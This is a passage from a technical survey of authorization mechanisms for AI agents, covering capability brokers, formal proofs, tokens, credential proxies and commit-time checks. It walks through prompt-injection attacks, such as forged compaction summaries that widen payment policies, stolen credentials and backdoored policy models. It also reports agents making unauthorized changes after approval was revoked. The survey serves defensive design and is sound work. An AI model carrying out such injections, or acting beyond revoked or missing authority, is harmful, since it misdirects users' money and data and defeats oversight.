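The middle inclusion, Req(a) ⊆ P, is the check, and it fails if a predicate accepts something it shouldn't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports such a bug in an early version of ScopeGate, a component that checks agents' payments. That version compared the amount with an upper limit, and NaN ("not a number") got past the comparison. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit.

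For the last inclusion, P ⊆ B, the broker intersects every proposed change in the agent's authority with the ceiling:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

This lets an agent start with little authority and gain more, perhaps after its code passes some tests. An agent may be able to fake such evidence, but P still cannot grow beyond B, the limit the user has already accepted. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

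The premises of the theorem correspond closely to parts of CapScope:

| Premise | What it supports | Counterpart in CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The chain applies to every effect | A hook that can block each tool call before it runs |
| Sound description of effects | Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) | None for programs that a command starts; a sandbox has to supply it |
| Sound predicates | Req(a) ⊆ P | The tests on paths and commands |
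| Attenuating delegation | P ⊆ B for sub-agents | Derive |
| A broker the agent cannot alter | Every check runs as designed | Stores and code outside the model's reach |

If a user issues several grants, the bound becomes the union of their ceilings. Zhang and Zhang add the premise that each action must fall entirely under one grant. Without it, an agent with one grant to read repository A and another to write to repository B could combine the write operation from the second with the resource from the first and write to A, which neither grant allows. The proof of this version is again by induction, this time on the number of admitted actions. Each sub-agent's authority lies within its parent's, and the chain of parents is finite, so the chain ends at a ceiling that the user issued.

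### How much a computer has checked

The theorem resembles seL4's authority confinement, but Zhang and Zhang proved it by hand for an abstract broker. Two other projects have checked related proofs by computer.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent harness from Amazon written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The harness represents rights as tokens. It creates them when an agent starts, and every operation on files, Git repositories or the network requires a token as an argument. The theorems are about functions in the running code, and they establish that a sub-agent's grant at creation never exceeds what its parent can give, that no agent can issue a grant to itself, and that startup creates a token only for a right in the grant.

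In L3M, every descendant's authority lies within the grant recorded for the first agent plus each ancestor's own Git branches and mailboxes. The recorded grant alone is too narrow a bound even one level down, because a sub-agent also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. Proving the bound for a whole tree of agents exposed this mistake, which an informal argument could easily miss. The bound covers grants that agents issue, and stops applying if a person later issues a wider one.

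L3M has no theorem about an entire session. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks combine as intended. They also rely on a scan of the code during each build to prevent other code from forging a token, but they have not proved that the scan catches every case.

The other project models the agent and its broker mathematically instead of verifying a working harness. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to study agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted content. One of the brokers in this study keeps a set C of tools the agent may use, and updates it as follows:

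- When trusted input v arrives, C becomes C ∪ grantOn(v).
- When the agent reads untrusted content, C becomes C \ revokeOnU.
- When the agent calls a tool, C stays the same.

The function grantOn, which maps each trusted input to the tools it unlocks, and the set revokeOnU are fixed in advance, so C can grow only in response to trusted input. As in CapScope, nothing the model proposes adds to C, but here the agent can also lose rights by reading untrusted input. Dongol proves that if the broker withdraws every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them, an injection can leak only what the plan could have leaked anyway. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the times at which the model follows injections are fixed in advance, and that the attacker can't observe when messages are sent. Under this policy, an agent that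 has to answer an email after reading it can no longer send the reply.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Model output creates no new rights" can mean at least three things, and a system may satisfy one version without the next.

The weakest version of the claim that model output adds no rights is that every right descends from a trusted mint, which the induction proved for CapScope. This version doesn't limit the number of mints, and CapScope treats each user approval during a task as another mint. An agent could therefore start with three capabilities and finish with thirty, all descended from trusted mints.

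An attacker may also influence those approvals. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on agents' long-term memory, points out that what an agent displays can steer what the user types next, which the system treats as trusted. An approval can be broader than the user realizes. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the broker records permission for the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction then makes the model send private data first. This uses up the approval, so the user's reply never goes out. The right to send still came from the user, so the first version of the claim holds throughout.

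Some systems let a model mint capabilities. In *ToolFence* (2026), if an agent needs a capability that the initial plan lacks, a second model acts as judge and can grant it during the task. The judge receives the user's request and the general form of the proposed capability. For a payment, it might receive the rule that the recipient must come from the user, but not the account number. This gives an attacker less to work with, but the agent's rights can still grow because of a model's output. Every right descends from a trusted mint only if the judge counts as trusted.

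A stronger version is that authority never exceeds the ceiling, which rules out minting any rights after the task starts. CapScope satisfies this when approvals are switched off, as they were in its experiments, and Zhang and Zhang prove it for a single grant. But a broker can enforce a ceiling perfectly even if an attacker helped choose it.

The strongest version is that the ceiling is the same whatever the model writes. If u stands for all the trusted input and w for everything that any model in the system writes, including a model that helps to draft the policy, the condition is:

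B(u, w) = B(u, w′) for all w and w′

This is a noninterference property, meaning that changes to the models' text cannot change the ceiling. It applies only to the ceiling, so a model may still choose how to divide the authority below it among sub-agents. The broker must also enforce the ceiling, since the equation would hold even if nobody checked the limit.

The formulation is this reference's own. The closest published statement is Mellafe Zuvic's requirement for ScopeGate that no part of the policy come directly or indirectly from a model's output at any stage, including offline drafting. The argument is that if a model could expand its own limits, an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limits used to check it.

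### When the ceiling follows an attacker's text

In a long conversation, a system can enforce every ceiling and still let an attacker set one. When the conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the harness asks a model to summarize it and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) records 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

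This matters for systems such as Progent, in which a model writes a policy from the user's latest message and ordinary code then checks each tool call against it. Fei and colleagues describe a banking agent whose user asks how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an attacker's instruction to send them money. Progent blocks the payment, because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. When the conversation gets too long, it is summarized, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent writes its next policy from the summary, and that policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

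The attack doesn't need an instruction. In another test, the user asked the agent to pay the rent and gave the account number, but a notice from the attacker listed a different one. Policies written from a summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies written from the user's own words never allowed it. In all these cases, the agent's authority stayed within the ceiling.

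Better summaries can't fully solve this. Suppose an authorizer sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a forgery looks exactly like a legitimate record, the distance is 0 and the authorizer must accept both equally often. Models that write summaries often flag injected instructions, which look unlike anything in a normal record, but a plain account number has no unusual feature for them to flag.

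The remedy is to keep a reliable record of who wrote each message. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives, and after compaction the policy-writing model receives all the tagged messages in their original order. If any message is missing or altered, the model receives nothing and the agent can make no calls, so an attacker can prevent a policy from being written but can't influence its contents. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked runs with this defense, no attacker's action succeeded.

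Writing one policy at the first request and never changing it is simpler, but it works poorly when users go on to ask for other things. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a frozen policy, compared with 41 of 60 when the system wrote a new policy for each request. A practical ceiling for a long session therefore has to change when the user asks for something new, but only the user's words should be able to change it.

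### Which version CapScope satisfies

CapScope does not satisfy the strongest version, because a model proposes the ceiling, and a different proposal would have led to a different ceiling. In two of CapScope's 75 experimental runs, for example, the model left out permission to edit source files, which the repair needed, but it included that permission in other runs of the same repairs.

CapScope provides a ceiling that doesn't depend on anything a model writes after reading untrusted content. If the user's request contains no untrusted text, an attacker can influence the ceiling only through the project's file names. Progent with tagged messages has a similar guarantee because, although a model writes the policy, it reads only what the user wrote.

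This weaker guarantee may be enough against prompt injection, but it isn't enough against a compromised model. Mellafe Zuvic considers a model whose weights contain a backdoor that makes a certain phrase trigger an action chosen by whoever planted it. If CapScope used such a model to propose the ceiling, a harmless request containing the phrase could lead the model to propose far more than the task needs before any untrusted content arrived. Code that checks whether the proposal is well formed would not catch this. An ordinary model error could have the same result.

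Keeping models out of policy writing is one way to reach the strongest version. ScopeGate's operators set the permitted tools, the verified payment accounts and the spending limits, which stay fixed for the whole conversation. This works well for a payment agent that does the same job every day, but a coding agent gets a different job each time, and someone would have to write a new policy for each one.

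*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives capabilities from the user's authenticated request alone, so nothing the agent writes during the task can create or widen one. This would satisfy the strongest version if a fixed procedure turns the request into capabilities. If a model interprets the request instead, the system would be in the same position as CapScope.

A compromise is to use two ceilings. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a fixed outer policy that people set and a narrower inner policy derived from a model's reading of what the user wants. The inner policy can remove permissions but never add any. The strongest guarantee then holds for the outer policy, while the inner policy sets tighter limits with a weaker guarantee. In the signing-key example, the outer policy might forbid all writes outside the project. A compromised model could then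 widen the agent's permission from src/ to the rest of the project, but it could not let the agent write authorized_keys.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem limits which effects can happen, whether or not the user wanted them. Zhang and Zhang also check that each action serves the user's goal. This check requires judgment that may be wrong, but the proof doesn't rely on it, so the bound holds even if every such judgment is mistaken. For the same reason, the bound can't distinguish the attacker's edit to src/auth/keys.py from a legitimate repair.

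It also doesn't limit where information goes. An agent that may read a secret and may send messages can send the secret, because each effect lies within the ceiling. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in L3M, where an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. CapScope's read permissions apply only to the dedicated file-reading tool, so the commands it allows for navigation, such as grep, may still read files outside the project.

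The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent can finish its work. A broker that refuses every call satisfies it, and so does one whose ceiling permits everything the user's account can do. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling between these extremes. If it is too high, an attacker has more rights to misuse, and if it is too low, the agent has to stop and ask for approval, which reintroduces a step that an attacker may be able to influence.

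## The broker: from a proposed tool call to a performed effect

The non-amplification theorem represents the broker's entire check of whether a call falls within the agent's authority as one inclusion, Req(a) ⊆ P. A real broker starts with a tool name and arguments, works out what the call would do, and then has to carry out exactly what it checked. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay an electricity bill, and the model proposes calling the send_money tool with a recipient and an amount. A broker handles the call in six steps.

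| Step | What the broker does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Establishes which agent and session sent the call | One agent uses a grant issued to another |
| Resolve | Finds the one resource that the name refers to | The check approves one file and the tool opens another |
| Match | Looks for a capability that covers the operation and the resource | The call runs on the account's ambient authority |
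| Check limits | Tests the arguments, remaining uses, expiry and revocation | The payment goes to the wrong person, or goes out after the user has cancelled it |
| Perform | Carries out the call with a credential the model never sees | The agent copies the credential and no longer needs the broker |
| Record | Stores the decision and the outcome | After a crash, nobody knows whether the payment went through, and a retry may repeat it |

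The order of the broker's steps also matters. A broker that matches a name before resolving it may approve the wrong resource, and one that starts its record only after the payment may lose track of the payment. Even when every step is in order, the user might withdraw approval between the checks and the effect.

### Resolving names before checking them

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the second step with a short Java program that accepts a path only if it begins with /safe_dir/, and then converts the path to its canonical form, the one standard name for that location. The path /safe_dir/../ passes the test, but the two dots lead up one level, so its canonical form is /, the root of the file system. Similarly, a program that rejects ">" before decoding its input will let through "%3E", the encoded form of ">". MITRE recommends decoding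 the input and converting it to canonical form before checking it, and never decoding it twice.

Agent tools have had bugs of this kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its developers publish a sample server that gives agents access to chosen directories. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), a vulnerability record, describes how older versions could allow access to other files if their path began with the same characters as an allowed directory, so that permission for /work/project would also open /work/project-private. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) concerns symbolic links inside an allowed directory that led to files elsewhere. In both cases, the agent could reach files outside the allowed directories even if the list of those directories was correct.

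For a payment, the resource is less specific than a file. In the sample banking policy of AgentCap, a broker for agents that use MCP, the resource is bank_account/transfers, which includes transfers to anyone. Matching the operation and the resource therefore doesn't restrict who gets the money, so the check on arguments has to do that.

### Seven conditions for a token

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, divide the broker's work among three components. A wrapper receives the model's proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to allow it, and a gateway forwards it to the tool. When the policy engine allows a call, it issues a short-lived token, a signed record of the capability. The token has 13 fields:

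| Fields | For the electricity bill |
|---|---|
| Token identifier, time of issue, expiry | Expires 30 seconds after issue |
| Agent, session | The banking agent, in this session |
| Action, resource | Write, bank_account/transfers |
| Declared intent | pay_bill |
| Budget | One call |
| Trust score at issue | At least 0.8 |
| Prerequisites, exclusion groups | get_balance, financial_write |
| Reference to the audit record | The log entry for this decision |

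The engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which means withdrawing all its capabilities after earlier suspicious behavior.
2. The policy's catalog contains the requested capability, here send_money.
3. Protected arguments, here the recipient, have an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
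5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for the prerequisites in the same session, here one for reading the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a combination of capabilities that the policy forbids.

The declared intent is a label, such as pay_bill, that the model chooses from a fixed list and sends with the call. It ties the token to one approved purpose, so the agent can't obtain a token for one purpose and use it for another. The label is not evidence of what the call is for, because an injection that makes the model pay an attacker can also make it declare pay_bill.

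An attacker who controls the model can meet the sixth condition just as easily, by having it read the balance first. The third condition is harder to meet because it relies on records the model can't write. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and certain fields the application fills in, and others as untrusted, such as the text of a transaction note. AgentCap records which values came from which source. If the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the call. A number the user typed is acceptable, even if it also appears in an untrusted document.

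This check blocks some legitimate payments. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and only the file contains the account number, the policy must either accept the number from the file or block the payment. If it accepts the number, anyone who can edit the file can choose who gets paid.

The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it from t to t + 0.01(1 − t). AgentCap sandboxes the agent when the score falls below 0.3, which takes three anomalies in a row.

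These defaults fit badly with the sample banking policy, which requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. A single refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can pay anyone. If it tries sooner, it is refused again and the score falls further. An attacker who can't redirect the money could still prevent the payment by provoking one refused call. Suresh and Gao found that a legitimate request succeeded under all 23 settings of the trust rules they tried. However, one setting had a starting score of 0.6, so that request can't have required 0.8.

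### The separate gateway

The agent presents its token to the gateway, which verifies the signature and checks that the right agent is using the token for the action and resource it names. The signature proves that the policy engine issued the token and that nobody has altered it. The token doesn't record whether someone has since revoked it or how many calls remain in its budget, so the gateway looks these up. It also checks the expiry time, and forwards the call only if every check passes.

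The token has no field for the arguments, and Suresh and Gao do not include arguments among the gateway's checks. The policy engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, so the gateway relies on the wrapper to forward the recipient the engine approved. This is consistent with their threat model, which treats the wrapper as part of the trusted computing base. If a less trustworthy component carried the call between the two checks, the token would have to include a fingerprint of the arguments.

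This checking takes little time. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a simpler broker of about 160 lines of Python. It checks the token's signature, revocation status, sender and restrictions without calling a model.

### AgentCap on two benchmarks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with 949 attacked instances and 97 tasks without attacks. They also used InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked instances, and built 51 instances without attacks from its user tasks. For each domain, they wrote a policy from the descriptions of the tools and user tasks and froze it before the runs. They ran the same tasks and attacks with and without AgentCap.

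| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

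The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds. Some aimed only to make the agent write something in its reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value came from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The last two kinds come from gaps in the policies that were presumably still there when GPT-5.4 ran. The zero result for GPT-5.4 therefore probably reflects the model's own resistance as well as AgentCap's checks. None of the attacks was designed to get around AgentCap, and an attacker who knew which fields lacked labels could target those fields.

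Each figure comes from a single run. The reductions in successful attacks are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the losses on clean tasks are only three to seven tasks each, so a second run could give noticeably different losses.

Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, in which a model writes the policy during the task, by running both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. AgentCap did better on both security and usefulness. It finished 78.35% of the clean tasks, compared with 68.04% for Progent, and 74.88% under attack, compared with 59.64%. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. But people wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's user tasks, an advantage Progent didn't have. The difference in results may therefore be due more to who wrote the policies than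 to how the two systems enforce them.

Suresh and Gao also tested individual mechanisms in five small scenarios. In one, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler broker that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. A separate program that analyses policies before use found that no agent could obtain one of the capabilities in a customer-service policy, because a rule forbade combining its prerequisites.

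### Keeping the credential away from the agent

After the gateway approves a payment, some component has to prove to the bank that it may act for the user. If the agent holds the password or access token, it can contact the bank directly and bypass the broker. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement "authorization by exposure", because developers enable an action by giving the agent a reusable secret. An injection in one session can then compromise the account for as long as the secret works.

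Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this problem in *Scaling Managed Agents*. An early design of its hosted agent service ran the code Claude wrote in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower rights, but this would have relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens to where Claude couldn't access them. When Claude calls an external tool, a proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credentials from a vault and makes the call. Neither Claude nor the harness receives those credentials.

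*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a similar broker on the user's own machine, which makes web requests and runs remote commands for the agent. The paper describes a prototype and a plan to evaluate it.

Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If a proxy carries out every request, a hijacked agent can empty an account without learning the password. Yu and colleagues compared several systems that keep secrets away from agents and found that none tied the user's authorization to a specific operation. In their own protocol, SUDP, a component called the custodian stores the secret, and the user's device signs each operation that the custodian may perform with it.

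Suppose the agent proposes operation o, a payment of a certain amount to a certain account. The custodian creates r, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to the user's device with a description of o. If the user approves, the device signs:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means joining pieces of data. The label marks the signature as belonging to this step of the protocol. When the custodian receives the signed approval, it first deletes r from its list of unused numbers, and r stays deleted even if a later check fails. It then recomputes β from the operation it is about to perform and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the recipient, the fingerprint differs and verification fails. The custodian also rejects a repeated approval, because r is no longer on the list.

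The binding also depends on a canonical form for operations. If two different payments could have the same encoding, they would have the same fingerprint, and an attacker could substitute one for the other without breaking the hash function. The user's device must also display everything the fingerprint covers, or the user might approve an operation after seeing only part of it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules that cover part of this problem. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. To call a bank, for example, the server must obtain a separate token for the bank. A token stolen from one server is then useless at another that follows the rules. But authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that communicate with the client through standard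 input and output, usually on the same machine, the MCP specification recommends taking credentials from the environment. An agent that can run commands in that environment may be able to read the credentials, as in Anthropic's early design.

### When a right lapses before the effect

Even if every check succeeds, the right can disappear before the effect happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner revokes the only approval for it. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a check that looks only for changes to them still passes, and the release goes out without permission. The approval can also remain while the thing approved changes, as when a user approves the command "sh ./script.sh" and someone rewrites the script before it runs.

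Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories in which an approval didn't cover what the product then did. They concern the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In five cases, including the rewritten script, something changed after the approval. In the other 12, the approval didn't match the action from the start. For instance, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments and then ran it with them. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they illustrate possible failures but don't measure how common those failures are.

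Agents don't reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro told agents to modify something only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. Without a notice, four of the five models each made an unauthorized change in 25 to 34 of 36 tasks. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 tasks that its provider's safety filter didn't refuse. A timely notice reduced the number to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the two Claude models, but two smaller models still made 10 and 15 unauthorized changes. Even an agent that obeys every notice can't respond to a revocation that arrives after its last check.

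Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check to the service that makes the change, such as the bank or the code repository. The service checks the authorization and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can happen between the two. An earlier check by the broker is still useful for refusing bad calls quickly, but its result is provisional.

The service looks for a complete justification J for the exact effect c, where c consists of an identifier, the target, the operation and a fingerprint of the content. J must contain an approval of c that is still in force, and the facts that the approval relied on must still be true. Any earlier steps must be complete, the request must match c, and nobody may have cancelled that branch of the work. One justification has to meet all of these conditions:

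∃J ∀k: J meets condition k

The same justification must meet every condition, which is stronger than requiring each condition to be met by some justification (∀k ∃J). Suppose approval 3 allows a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. Its owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, while approval 3 remains in force. A service that checks the conditions separately could accept approval 3 as proof that an approval is in force and approval 4 as proof that the version is current, and so make a change that no live approval covers. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every signed fact to name the justification it belongs to.

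The indivisible step is harder to arrange when one service stores the approvals and another makes the change. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation for the exact effect. The reservation includes the expected version of the resource, an expiry time and a nonce (a number that works only once). The second service marks the nonce as used in the same database transaction that makes the change. If the transaction fails, neither the change nor the mark is saved, and if it succeeds, no one can use the reservation again.

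If the owner revokes the approval after the approval service has issued a reservation, the reservation still works until it expires. This happens at most τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and each clock is within ε of the true time. Shortening τ reduces the risk but makes more reservations expire before anyone uses them.

In tests with coding agents, a repository that checked only for changes to its own contents accepted all 12 releases that GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made after a revocation. With commit-time authorization, it accepted none. In 11 of 12 comparable runs, the agents then released their work to a test site for which they had separate approval, as their instructions allowed. The extra logic added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same final check.

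Changes fail more often when many agents work on the same resource. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at the same moment, only one succeeded each time, because its change created a new version of the ticket and invalidated the other 15 reservations. Those 15 workers would have needed fresh approval.

### What the Lean proof covers

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that a mathematical model of this design never makes an unauthorized change. The model allows approvals to disappear, versions to advance and branches to be cancelled between any two steps. If σ is the state just before a change, c the effect and 𝒞 the set of justifications presented for it, the theorem is:

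for every change in the log, some J ∈ 𝒞 is valid for c in state σ

The proof works because the service searches for a valid justification in the same step that makes the change. Another theorem shows that a service that accepts a reservation makes exactly the change named in it and rejects any later use of the same nonce.

Lean also checked counterexamples that show why the assumptions matter. If the service relies on an earlier search, it can make an unauthorized change after a revocation. If another program can write to the resource directly, the theorem doesn't apply to those writes. If the policy leaves out a relevant fact, the service can follow the policy and still make a forbidden change. The proof also assumes correct signatures. The result about ticket versions also requires that the issuing services record the right version and never reuse an identifier.

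Unlike the seL4 proofs, these have no formal connection to running code. They don't show that Santos-Grueiro's Python services match the model, or that a service keeps its record of used nonces after a crash. The two prototypes that span separate services don't meet the assumption about recording versions, so the stronger result about ticket versions doesn't cover them.

### Repeated requests and the final record

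A nonce prevents an agent from using the same token twice, but it doesn't prevent the broker from issuing a second token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. A user approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent asks again, the broker treats this as a new request and issues a new token, and the user pays twice.

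Agents often propose an equivalent call again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested agents built on three model families with 282 high-risk actions and interrupted them in four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time. The rate was highest, at 58%, after a lost confirmation.

The broker therefore has to count uses of the approval, whichever token carries it. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record for each pair of an action and a user confirmation, with a budget of permitted uses. A repeated request falls under the existing record and gets no new budget. The system must also recognize the same action in different wording. In a test, it mistook 13.9% of equivalent calls for new ones without rules for each tool, and 0.9% with them.

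Each use goes through three states: issued, prepared and committed. The broker marks it as prepared before calling the bank and as committed when the bank confirms. If the broker waited until after the payment to write anything down, a crash in between would erase all evidence of it. If it recorded the payment as complete beforehand, a crash could leave the bill unpaid with the budget spent. The prepared state tells the restarted broker that the outcome is unknown. It then repeats the request with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognize a repeat and return the earlier result. This gives:

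effects ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ b

Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the software 12,000 times at different points and found no duplicate effects. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, not from a special token. In the same tests, SUDP blocked repeated use of one grant but allowed a new grant for the same confirmation. That result seems to depend on how the test reused confirmations, since Yu and colleagues' protocol requires a new signature for each grant.

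The broker also needs a log that people can inspect later. AgentCap creates the log entry in the same branch of code that makes the decision, and puts a reference to it in the token before signing, so a forgotten logging call can't leave a payment with no recorded reason. It also logs refusals, which record an agent's failed attempts to find gaps.

The first inequality depends on the bank. If the bank ignores idempotency keys, a broker that restarts in the prepared state can't safely repeat the request, because the first payment may have gone through. The broker has to check with the bank or leave the payment for the user to resolve.

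## Writing an exact grant before untrusted content is read

A broker enforces whatever grant it receives, so its protection depends on how well the grant is written. The safest time to write the grant is before the agent reads anything an attacker may have influenced. But at that point the writer has only the user's request and the organization's own records, and may not know which file, supplier or amount the task will involve.

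A grant can fix the operation, the resource, particular argument values, the recipient, the number of uses and the lifetime. A broker can compare each of these with a proposed call. Purpose is harder to check, because a payment has the same arguments whatever it is for. A grant can limit purpose only through something the broker can check, such as an invoice number that must match an unpaid entry in the accounts.

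### Paying one invoice at three levels of exactness

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Northgate Printing £480 for invoice 2031. The firm keeps a list of suppliers' verified account numbers. The agent will open the invoice, a PDF from outside the firm, and an attacker has hidden instructions in it. Before the agent opens the file, the harness could write any of these grants:

- Broad: any call to the payment tool during this session.
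- Bounded: one payment of up to £500 to Northgate's listed account within the next hour.
- Exact: one payment within the next hour whose arguments match a stored hash. They are the firm's account, Northgate's account, £480.00 and the reference "2031".

| Injected action | Broad | Bounded | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £480 to the attacker's account | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Pay Northgate £500 | Runs | Runs | Refused |
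| Pay Northgate £480 with a customer's details in the reference | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| Pay Northgate correctly, then pay again | Both run | Only the first runs | Only the first runs |
| Pay Northgate correctly while the firm is disputing the invoice | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The bounded grant allows 50,000 possible amounts, counted in pence, and any text that fits in the reference field. The reference appears on Northgate's bank statement, so an attacker who works there could use it to receive the firm's data. The exact grant allows only the payment the user asked for, though that payment may no longer be a good idea.

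An exact grant needs every value before the agent reads untrusted content. If the user had said only "pay the attached invoice", the amount would have to come from the PDF, and a hash of that amount would commit the grant to whatever the attacker wrote there. The harness could instead use the bounded grant, with the supplier list and a standard spending limit. It could also let the agent read the invoice and then ask a person to approve the exact payment, but that approval would create the right when the untrusted text is already in the context.

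### A task may have no smallest grant

The principle of least privilege says that a program should have only the rights its job requires. This suggests that each task has one smallest set of rights, but Zhang and Zhang show that it may have several. Let Plan(S, q) be the set of action sequences that complete task step q from state S. As before, Req(a) is the set of effects that the broker understands action a to request. They define the authority a step needs as a family of sets:

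Need(S, q) = {X : some α ∈ Plan(S, q) has Req(a) ⊆ X for every action a in α}

A set X of effects belongs to the family if it permits at least one complete plan. Any set that contains X then belongs too, but the family may have no member that all the others contain.

For example, the agent might pay Northgate by bank transfer, which needs the right to make a transfer, or by entering the company's card number on Northgate's website, which needs the rights to read the card number and send it to the website. The two plans share no rights, so granting only what they have in common would not let the agent pay, and granting both sets would give it more rights than either plan needs. Someone has to choose a plan before "exactly what the task needs" has a definite meaning, and the agent may get stuck if that plan fails.

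The harness has to limit the agent's rights before the agent chooses a plan, and the agent can then choose any plan that fits within those limits. Zhang and Zhang reject waiting for a plan and granting whatever it needs, because an attacker who has influenced the agent has also influenced its plan and would therefore influence which rights the harness grants.

### People as authors

Users seem the natural people to write a grant, since the agent acts with their rights. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another had a model review the actions, and the rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow",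 "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the participant approved them when asked, and 15 because of an "allow" rule. The study can't isolate the cause because the groups differed in several ways, and the agent overreached without any attacker. But most of the rules didn't work as grants, because an "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent has proposed an action, and by then the agent may have read untrusted content.

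An operator can instead write a grant template once and let ordinary code fill it in for each task. For supplier payments, the code might take the account from the supplier list and the amount from a form the user completes. No model takes part, so an injection has nothing to influence. However, the operator must write a template for every kind of task.

### Policies that a model writes and revises

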